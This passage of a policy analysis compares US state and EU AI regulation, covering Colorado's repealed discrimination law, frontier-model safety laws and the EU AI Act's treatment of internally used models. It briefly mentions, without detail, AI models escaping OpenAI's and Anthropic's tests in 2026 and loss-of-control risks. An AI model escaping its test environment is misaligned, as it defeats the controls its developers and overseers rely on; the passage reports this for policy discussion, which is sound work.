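|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No special duty; existing state discrimination law applies |
| Risk management | Risk programme and annual impact assessments | Neither |
| Reports to the attorney general | Required when a company discovers discrimination | Not required |
| People affected | Notice, correction of data and an appeal | Notice, correction of data and a right to ask for human review |
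| Start | February 2026, later moved to 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The last rows show what the advocates kept. Under the new law, a company that uses a covered system to help reject someone must describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Developers must give their customers documentation on training data, limitations and human review. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation but, until 2030, must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem if it can be fixed. People cannot sue under the act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American digital-rights group, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that many of the industries most likely to use such systems are exempt.

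Legislators repealed the act after two years of trying to change it. They failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session, and Polis called a special session that year partly to address the act, but legislators only moved its starting date. In March 2026 Polis released a draft replacement. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April to block the original act, and on 24 April the US Justice Department asked to join the case. The same day, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed with xAI to suspend enforcement (Proskauer, *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, 2026), and a judge ordered the pause three days later.

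Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May and finished work on it on 12 May. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. xAI's lawsuit may have hurried them, but it did not start the effort, because Polis had published his draft before xAI sued. Businesses had raised objections before either event. The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also connects the repeal with a wider worry about overregulation, and cites the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules as an example. EU negotiators agreed on that delay only in May 2026, too late to have started Colorado's rethink, though the Commission had proposed it in November 2025.

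Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, sponsored both Colorado's 2024 AI law and the bill that replaced it. He told CBS News, in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), that the first law was "pretty aggressive" and that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time". These remarks from the first law's own sponsor are clear evidence against a first-mover advantage in Colorado.

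Business and advocacy groups are already pressing Colorado over the rules for the replacement law. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce asked the state to wait at least twelve months after publishing its final rules before applying them (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules in the same consultation.

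### Did Washington single out Colorado?

Colorado's was the only state law that President Trump criticised by name in his executive order of 11 December 2025. According to the order (Federal Register, 2025), the law's ban on algorithmic discrimination might "force AI models to produce false results". Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones, and other agencies to consider withholding grants from the states concerned. The order could not cancel any state law because the president generally needs Congress for that, as Bullock (2025) explained in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*.

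The complaint about false results has some basis. A law that required equal error rates for two groups could make a score less accurate, a problem familiar from the COMPAS dispute. But Colorado's act specified no such measure and defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differences in treatment or impact, so the complaint was speculative.

The Justice Department (2026) made a different argument in court, alleging that requiring companies to prevent unintended differences between racial groups or between the sexes violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It also objected that the act exempted systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Officials described the law as forcing "woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) on companies. No court ruled on these claims before the legislature repealed the provisions.

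The intervention appears to have been the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The FTC continued the campaign after the repeal, proposing a policy in July 2026 on AI companies that distort their systems' answers for ideological reasons. Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) noted that the proposal still cited Colorado's repealed ban.

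A leaked draft of Trump's order also attacked California's SB 53 for resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk, as quoted in *Rumored Trump EO*. White House staff removed that passage before Trump signed the order. Bullock thought the change made federal action against SB 53 less likely, but still probable. In March 2026, Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) predicted that officials would target the frontier AI laws of California and New York first. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that the White House proposed that month that Congress override state AI rules on both safety and discrimination.

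The prediction about which laws would be attacked first was wrong, since Colorado's law was the first to be challenged in court. By August the Justice Department was also supporting xAI against a Minnesota ban on AI that makes nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Federal officials were therefore hostile to state regulation generally, but they attacked Colorado's discrimination law earlier and in more openly partisan terms.

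### The laws on frontier models

Safety advocates began with a defeat in September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable damage. He objected, among other things, that the bill regulated models by size, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. The EU had reasoned the same way in 2021, when it put no duties on models without a declared use. Newsom's veto message shows that the habit of regulating AI by its use could work against a safety law, though it doesn't show that he took the idea from the EU.

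Leicht wrote in December 2024 that SB 1047 had left behind an organised opposition that would probably be more effective next time. But Newsom signed the next attempt, SB 53, in September 2025, and two other states followed.

| Law | Signed | Main duties of large frontier developers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
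| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Similar duties, with an annual independent audit from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

California's law defines catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the permanent loss of control that safety researchers feared in 2018, but the law lists loss of control as one way such an incident could happen. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that New York had opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster called the Illinois audit requirement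 the first in any state in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute had failed to get compulsory outside audits into the EU Act.

These laws are modest. Bullock described SB 53 as a light transparency law that requires safety protocols "of the sort that every frontier developer already creates and publishes". Developers write their own frameworks and, outside Illinois, need not hire anyone to check them. Legislators had no earlier statute to build on, but they could turn companies' voluntary practice into a legal duty and learn from the failure of SB 1047.

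### What the comparison can show

Across four early cases, how much a measure required is a better predictor of its fate than whether fairness or safety advocates arrived first. SB 1047 and Colorado's 2024 act both relied on a duty of reasonable care, and both failed, one by veto and the other by repeal. SB 53 and Colorado's 2026 law rely mostly on disclosure, and both have survived so far. The earliest broad discrimination law is gone and three later safety laws survive, but this is weak evidence that arriving first did not help, because it compares the most ambitious fairness law with the least demanding version of the safety agenda.

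The number of companies affected probably matters too. Colorado's act would have applied to a great many employers, lenders, insurers and hospitals, most of which had never assessed an algorithm for bias. The frontier laws put their main duties on a handful of very large developers, so legislators who voted for them had few local businesses to offend. One of those developers, Anthropic, publicly supported SB 53, though Bullock reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that measures like the RAISE Act interfered unconstitutionally with trade between states.

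The states also differ in politics and wealth. Polis supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, while Weiser and 39 other attorneys general opposed it, so Colorado's own governor was an unreliable defender of its law. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act by a large majority, and voters there strongly supported it. Bullock also quotes an argument that rich states such as California and New York can afford to lose federal broadband money, which poorer states need. Colorado's governor might also have wanted to weaken a frontier law if the state had passed one in 2024.

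Models became much more capable between New York City's vote in 2021 and California's in 2025, which gave safety advocates the kind of evidence they had lacked in the COMPAS years. The escapes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests cannot explain the first two frontier laws, because the companies disclosed the escapes only in July 2026. Growing capability does not explain the repeal in Colorado either, because better models did not make discrimination in hiring less likely and more employers were using them.

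The change of president hurt both communities, and its effect is the hardest to separate from the other factors. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, recalls that Vice-President JD Vance opened his speech at the Paris AI summit in early 2025 by refusing to talk about AI safety. Trump's officials could also try constitutional arguments against either kind of law, because the order named interference with interstate commerce and compelled disclosure as possible grounds. But their political attacks centred on discrimination rules, and Bullock noted that their AI plan of July 2025 seemed to take future AI's dangers to public safety quite seriously. With a different election result, Colorado might have kept its act in a delayed and amended form, although Polis's objections and the failed session of 2025 suggest that the act would have changed anyway.

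An early start helped fairness advocates where they had a general statute with room for later rules. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (2026), California's privacy law contained little more than a placeholder on automated decisions, and the state has since used it to write detailed regulations. Colorado's legislators then chose exemptions similar to California's, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). Other states can therefore adopt an early rule's exceptions as well as its duties.

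The laws also differ in age. Colorado repealed its act two years after the governor signed it, and none of the frontier laws is that old. California's regulations on automated decisions, Colorado's replacement act and New York's RAISE Act all take effect on 1 January 2027.

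## What did the safety community lose by arriving late, and what did it get back?

The AI safety community has since won much of what it failed to win before 2021. The AI Act now puts duties on the makers of the most capable models, and a central EU office enforces them. But companies can release a model without permission, the EU has no special liability rules for AI disasters, and it is unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only in-house. A larger or earlier lobby might not have changed all of this, because the Commission also turned down requests that safety researchers made in time.

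### Is attention a fixed space?

One explanation for the safety community's late start is that the political agenda had limited room for AI, and fairness advocates had already taken it up. Since the release of ChatGPT, critics of the safety community have worried about the reverse, that warnings about extinction push present harms aside. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and responds to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called for an end to talk about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee thought that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, but warned that exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers.

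Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this worry on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about catastrophic risks from AI. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone similar across groups. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

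The table shows how much reading about existential risk changed the average rating.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

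Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected their results for the number of tests, after which only +0.28, +0.18 and +0.25 were statistically significant. People who read about catastrophe worried more about it, and they generally did not worry less about present harm. The main sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in June. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

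This is good evidence about public opinion, but not about how lawmakers divide their time. A participant can rate every risk nine out of ten, but a committee that spends an afternoon on biological weapons has less time for hiring software. Hoes herself concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not show how institutions set agendas, spend money and direct regulators' attention. The experiments also address the critics' worry more directly than the safety community's. Hoes and Gilardi report the effects of existential headlines, but do not estimate whether years of talk about discrimination led people to neglect catastrophe.

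*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a small study of opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023, found 74 that were really about AI. Of these, 31 were mainly about short-term risks, 11 about long-term or hypothetical ones, and 32 about neither. Politicians wrote 14 of the pieces and non-governmental organisations wrote 10, but none of those 24 were about long-term risk. One mathematician contributed to four of the 11 pieces on long-term risk. After ChatGPT appeared, both kinds of warning became more common, though pieces on short-term risks increased more. Total attention grew, so neither side needed to take space from the other.

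Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, questioned 29 European policymakers, researchers and other experts over two rounds in mid-2024, more than a year after extinction had become a regular subject in the press. In the first round, 55% were especially concerned about concentrated power and 41% about algorithmic discrimination, and several wrote that near- and mid-term risks worried them more than existential ones. Only 22 of the 203 people invited answered that round, so the percentages are rough. Still, neither study found any sign that talk of catastrophe had displaced European experts' concern about present harms.

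AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin group that campaigned for public registers of AI systems in 2020, makes a stronger argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). Loi and colleagues accept that AI poses long-term risks, but object to multiplying a small chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live. If a trillion future lives are at stake, for example, a 1% chance of losing them counts as ten billion deaths, which outweighs any present injustice. They argue that people who reason this way cannot treat present harms as comparably important, so cooperation with them is bound to be one-sided. They also point to the influence of Open Philanthropy, which they say has spent $336 million on AI safety research, and whose fellowship programme placed an adviser with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators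 who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

Loi and colleagues' objection applies to advocates who count future generations in this way, but few of the safety community's requests in Brussels depended on doing so. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI asked officials in 2020 to multiply probability by severity, which they can do without counting anyone who is not yet born. Loi and colleagues also don't show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination. They claim that long-term risks suit technology companies because such risks don't threaten current business models, but this is hard to reconcile with Google's attempt in 2023 to stop the special tier for very capable models.

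According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms depends on several causal claims. Critics who blame this talk for the rush of investment in AI must show that it caused the investment and that the investment then took effort away from present harms. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment. The paper concedes that warnings could distract people if they are abstract, concern only systems that do not exist and explicitly play down current harms.

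Other critics look for the effect in the AI Act itself. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argued that the new enthusiasm for safety had already shifted the law's focus away from structural harms such as discrimination. The evidence was a change of wording from the 2021 draft, where "safety" mostly meant the safety of people, to a December 2023 press release in which Parliament promised that AI itself would be "safe". This evidence is weak, because a press release is not the law and the same sentence also promised respect for fundamental rights.

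The Code of Practice is a better example. Its drafters removed large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that companies must always assess, but kept loss of control. Nothing limited that list to four entries, so they could have kept both. The opposite theory, that concern about discrimination kept catastrophic risks off the agenda, cannot explain why the Commission dismissed "speculative" issues in 2017, before it had drafted any AI rules on discrimination.

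### What came back

The safety community's losses are easier to identify in specific rules than in something as vague as attention. The table compares EU law in December 2026 with requests that an early safety lobby could have made between 2018 and 2021. Researchers in Cambridge and Oxford did make some of these requests.

| Matter | Possible early request | EU law now | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
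| What the law regulates | Duties for makers of general-purpose systems, whatever their stated purpose | Rules for uses, with separate rules for models on the market | Partly |
| Models used inside a company | Duties that begin with training or first internal use | Disputed | Partly |
| Thresholds and duties | Records of computing power, and attention to unlikely but severe harm | Extra duties for the most capable models | Largely |
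| Approval before release | An independent check that a company must pass | No approval needed | No |
| Liability | Strict liability for large-scale harm, with compulsory insurance | General product liability only | No |
| Enforcement | A central EU body with technical staff | The AI Office, with a small safety unit | Largely |

GPT-3 is the clearest example of the change in what the law regulates. The 2021 proposal attached no duties to it unless its maker declared a high-risk use. According to the European Commission, a model that generates language now counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, and GPT-3's took about three times that many. A company that put such a model on the market today would have the four basic duties, whatever its customers did with it.

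Legislators kept the use-based design and added the model rules on top of it. A model's maker still takes on duties because it puts a product on the market, as a lift manufacturer does. This approach works badly for dangers that arise before anyone sells anything. But giving models a separate chapter also had an advantage, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules and left the model rules on schedule. If legislators had put general-purpose models in the high-risk class, as the French presidency's draft largely did, the model makers' duties might have been postponed too.

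Some researchers doubt that regulating models is the right goal. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that has long studied accidents in software-controlled machinery. In this view, safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, its users and the organisation that runs it, so nobody can build safety into a model alone. A hospital and a bank could use the same model with very different results. Dobbe would therefore see little gain in switching earlier from regulating uses to regulating models. The argument is convincing for most accidents but less so for some catastrophic risks. If a model can explain how to make a biological weapon, a thief who steals its weights can get that explanation however carefully the company ran its service.

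### Models used inside a company

AI companies often use their best models internally before selling them. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimated in May 2026 that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites both figures and calls it an open question whether the Act applies to internal use.

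The difficulty comes from the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system, which is a working tool that contains a model, such as a coding assistant. The Act covers companies that put a system "into service", which it defines to include supplying the system for their own use in the EU. For a model alone, the Act refers only to placing it on the market, and a company that keeps a model to itself could argue that it has not done so.

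A recital helps close this gap. When a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the Act is supposed to treat the model as if it were on the market. Pistillo finds this the more persuasive argument for covering internal models, because staff at frontier companies usually work with a model through a system that gives it tools and permissions.

The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly says that the rules apply to internal processes that fail either condition. They would clearly cover a model that ranks a company's own job applicants. It is less clear whether they would cover a model that helps design the company's next model. The company might call the work research, since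 the Act exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Officials might reply that the next model is a product.

The EU AI Act probably does not apply when a Californian company's American staff use a model and nobody uses its output in Europe. California's SB 53, by contrast, explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from "internal use" of their frontier models.

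The Commission has done little to settle how the duties apply while a company is still developing a model. It had said that the AI Office would explain this, but its guidelines contain no significant explanation, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final versions. The escapes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in 2026 made this a practical problem.

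An early lobby could have asked for duties that begin when a company starts to train a model above a certain size. The Cambridge researchers came close in 2020 when they asked for records of computing power. Nobody seems to have explicitly asked the Commission for rules on internal use. That request would have needed unusual foresight, because few people then expected companies to give unreleased models broad access to their own computers.

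### Duties, approval and liability

The safety community recovered the most ground in the duties placed on AI companies. In 2019 the Commission's expert group cut a passage that warned of AI losing "alignment with human values". Five years later, one of the Act's recitals listed control problems related to "alignment with human intent" among the risks of general-purpose models. Recitals do not impose duties by themselves, but the Code includes loss of control among the risks that companies must always assess. Computing power, which the 2021 proposal treated only as something to document, now helps determine which models get extra scrutiny.

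The weakness in these duties is that companies set their own limits for acceptable risk, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different chances of disaster. The duties themselves are binding, and the Commission can enforce them with fines. The documents that explain them are not. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a critical essay on the law, complains of hundreds of pages of non-binding guidelines, codes and templates on general-purpose models.

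The law still doesn't require approval before release, and the Code's requirement for independent evaluators only partly makes up for that. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but by then people may have been using it for weeks, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

Lateness does not explain this gap well, because safety researchers asked for independent testing ten months before the proposal appeared. The Commission would not require outside checks even for most hiring and policing tools, so safety advocates would have faced the same resistance whenever they asked.

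The safety community had no settled position on liability to defend. In 2017, for example, Carrick Flynn was unsure about strict liability, under which developers would pay for accidents even if they had taken care. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and announced in 2025 that it would withdraw it. That leaves the EU's general law on defective products, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which is meant to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. According to a recital that Pistillo quotes, it covers software that companies supply for a price. Claimants have to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness.

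These liability rules might work reasonably well for a faulty medical program. They are a weak deterrent against a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and an accident might kill the people who would have sued. Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to check the company's precautions beforehand, but the EU has not adopted it for AI. Rights groups also wanted better ways for victims to obtain redress, and they were in Brussels from the start, so arriving early did not guarantee success here either.

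### The enforcing body

The 2021 proposal for the AI Act relied mainly on national authorities. A safety lobby could have asked for a European body with its own engineers, since few national governments can afford to hire people who understand frontier models. The Act now gives the AI Office sole responsibility for general-purpose models, while authorities across 27 countries supervise hiring tools and other high-risk systems. So the safety community, despite arriving late, has a more centralised enforcer than the fairness advocates, who had campaigned for years.

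The experts consulted by Ojanen and colleagues broadly agreed that European AI rules would stay useful over time more because of how officials implemented and enforced them than because of their original scope or technical detail. If so, the safety community has recovered the most important thing it lost, which is influence over implementation and enforcement. But the study collected opinions and did not follow any law over time, and only one or two people from industry took part in each round. The AI Office's safety unit is also small, which limits how many companies it can examine closely.

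### The case that delay cost a great deal

Some members of the safety community regret not trying to persuade the public sooner. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, the post *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* asked why nobody had prepared plans to persuade the wider public before the spring of 2023. The contributor accepted that technical research had started early and that researchers had tried to reach experts in neighbouring fields.

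The remaining gaps in the Act support this view to some extent. The Commission's 2021 proposal included no duties for foundation models, so in 2022 and 2023 safety advocates had to persuade governments to add them. When France, Germany and Italy turned against the rules for these models in November 2023, they were opposing a recent addition. If the Commission had included the duties from the start, those governments would have had to argue for removing part of its proposal. Companies would also have had less reason to see the duties as a hasty reaction to ChatGPT.

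Negotiators also had little time. Silicon Continent attributes the confusing rules on general-purpose models partly to the hurry to finish before the Parliament's and Commission's terms ended in 2024. After three years of discussing model duties, legislators might have written outside testing or a risk limit into the Act instead of leaving much of the detail to a voluntary code. But the same essay points out that the high-risk categories predate that rush and considers them badly designed too, so more time does not reliably produce clearer law.

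Other advocates argue that politicians were easier to persuade than the community had believed. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, another LessWrong post, describes how the campaign group ControlAI sent unsolicited emails to members of both houses of the British Parliament. It got 60 meetings, and 20 of the politicians signed a statement treating extinction from AI as a serious risk. The result surprised people in AI safety. But ControlAI sent its emails after ChatGPT had made the subject familiar, so the result does not show how politicians would have responded in 2019. Politicians who accept a meeting are also more open to persuasion than those who ignore the email, and signing a statement carries much less political risk than voting for an unpopular law.

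*The bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) argues that the mistake continues. It reports that American AI safety organisations employ about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The writer, who heads a think tank that does this kind of advocacy and admits to having a stake in the conclusion, also gives a personal estimate that most of the world's leading policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Figures from a United Nations dialogue on AI are more solid than that estimate. Only one of 1,534 written submissions mentions "takeover", and fewer than 1% explicitly mention existential risk. But advocates may have avoided those words on purpose. The Future of Life Institute's 2022 paper on general-purpose AI, part of the institute's most successful campaign, did not mention extinction either.

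The best evidence that pressure could have worked comes from the fairness side. The Commission added its four bans within fourteen months, while rights groups were running an organised campaign. Nobody ran a comparable campaign on general-purpose systems before the proposal appeared.

### The case that delay cost little

Other advocates think the community lost little before 2021, and some worry that it later moved too soon. In 2021, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy found very little agreement about which policies would help. A lobby with no agreed aims could have used its influence to support a harmful rule. The LessWrong post *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* argues that this danger remains, because governments can easily adopt AI rules for reasons unrelated to extinction, and those rules can make it harder to pass the ones that would prevent it.

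The AI Act's history has not borne out that fear so far. The Commission wrote a law about product safety and fundamental rights, and others later added rules on loss of control, using the law's definitions, fines and place on the legislative calendar. If no AI bill had been under negotiation in 2022, the French presidency would have had nothing to amend, and safety advocates would have had to wait for the Commission to propose one.

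Leicht thinks the period after ChatGPT was too early for binding safety rules. A law about future dangers requires paperwork and reports at once, but its benefits come later, and people may not notice that a disaster was prevented. He would have put more effort into government bodies such as Britain's AI Safety Institute, which built expertise and credibility without provoking much opposition. In December 2024 he doubted that the campaigns had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely. Three American states have since passed laws on frontier models, though these are less ambitious than what he had in mind.

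Jaan Tallinn and Thomas Metzinger were both members of the expert group in 2019, but their colleagues still cut the passage on AGI, which is further evidence that presence alone was not enough. In Britain, too, official recognition of the long-term risk in 2021 brought no duties for companies.

Each of these arguments has a gap. The community as a whole had no agreed demands, but a few researchers had worked out a useful list by the summer of 2020. Even if asking companies to keep records of their computing power had turned out to be a mistake, it would have done little damage. The community might also have agreed sooner if more of its members had been dealing with actual drafts. The 2019 decision, in a committee that worked by consensus, concerned a paragraph that named AGI, and the paragraph's critics objected to the subject itself. The decision is therefore weak evidence of whether officials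 would have accepted a dry request about suppliers of general-purpose components.

The argument that others' work could be extended depends on the Act still being unfinished when ChatGPT appeared. If the Act had passed in early 2022 with the Slovenian exemption, model makers would have had an explicit exemption to defend, and only the Commission could have proposed removing it. The EU can amend the Act, as the Digital Omnibus shows, but governments and companies both wanted that change.

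### Evidence that would separate the two views

The Commission's internal papers from 2020 and early 2021 would be the best evidence of how much the delay mattered. If officials never seriously discussed the Cambridge and Oxford warnings about general-purpose systems, a persistent lobby might have made them do so, and safety advocates lost a lot by arriving late. If officials discussed the warnings and rejected them to keep the law narrow, more lobbying would probably have achieved little. Corporate Europe Observatory has used internal documents to trace how companies lobbied over the same law, so a similar study of the earlier period may be possible.

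To settle whether attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention to discrimination, researchers would need to measure something limited, such as the hours parliamentary committees spent on each subject per year, grants, or regulators' staff. They could also repeat Hoes and Gilardi's experiment with officials and have them divide a fixed budget between the two. If officials who had read about extinction moved money away from discrimination cases, the critics would have the evidence they lack.

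Legislators left the detail to the voluntary Code. If companies that refused to sign it, such as Meta, test their models much less thoroughly than the signatories and the Commission cannot make them do more, then leaving the detail out of the Act was a real loss.

The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first legal test of whether a company must assess the risks of its models while it is still developing and testing them. If officials establish that it must, the late additions to the Act would cover much of what an early lobby could have wanted. But if the EU's courts decide that the exemption for testing before sale protects the companies, legislators will have to amend the Act to cover the kind of accident that safety researchers were warning about in 2018.
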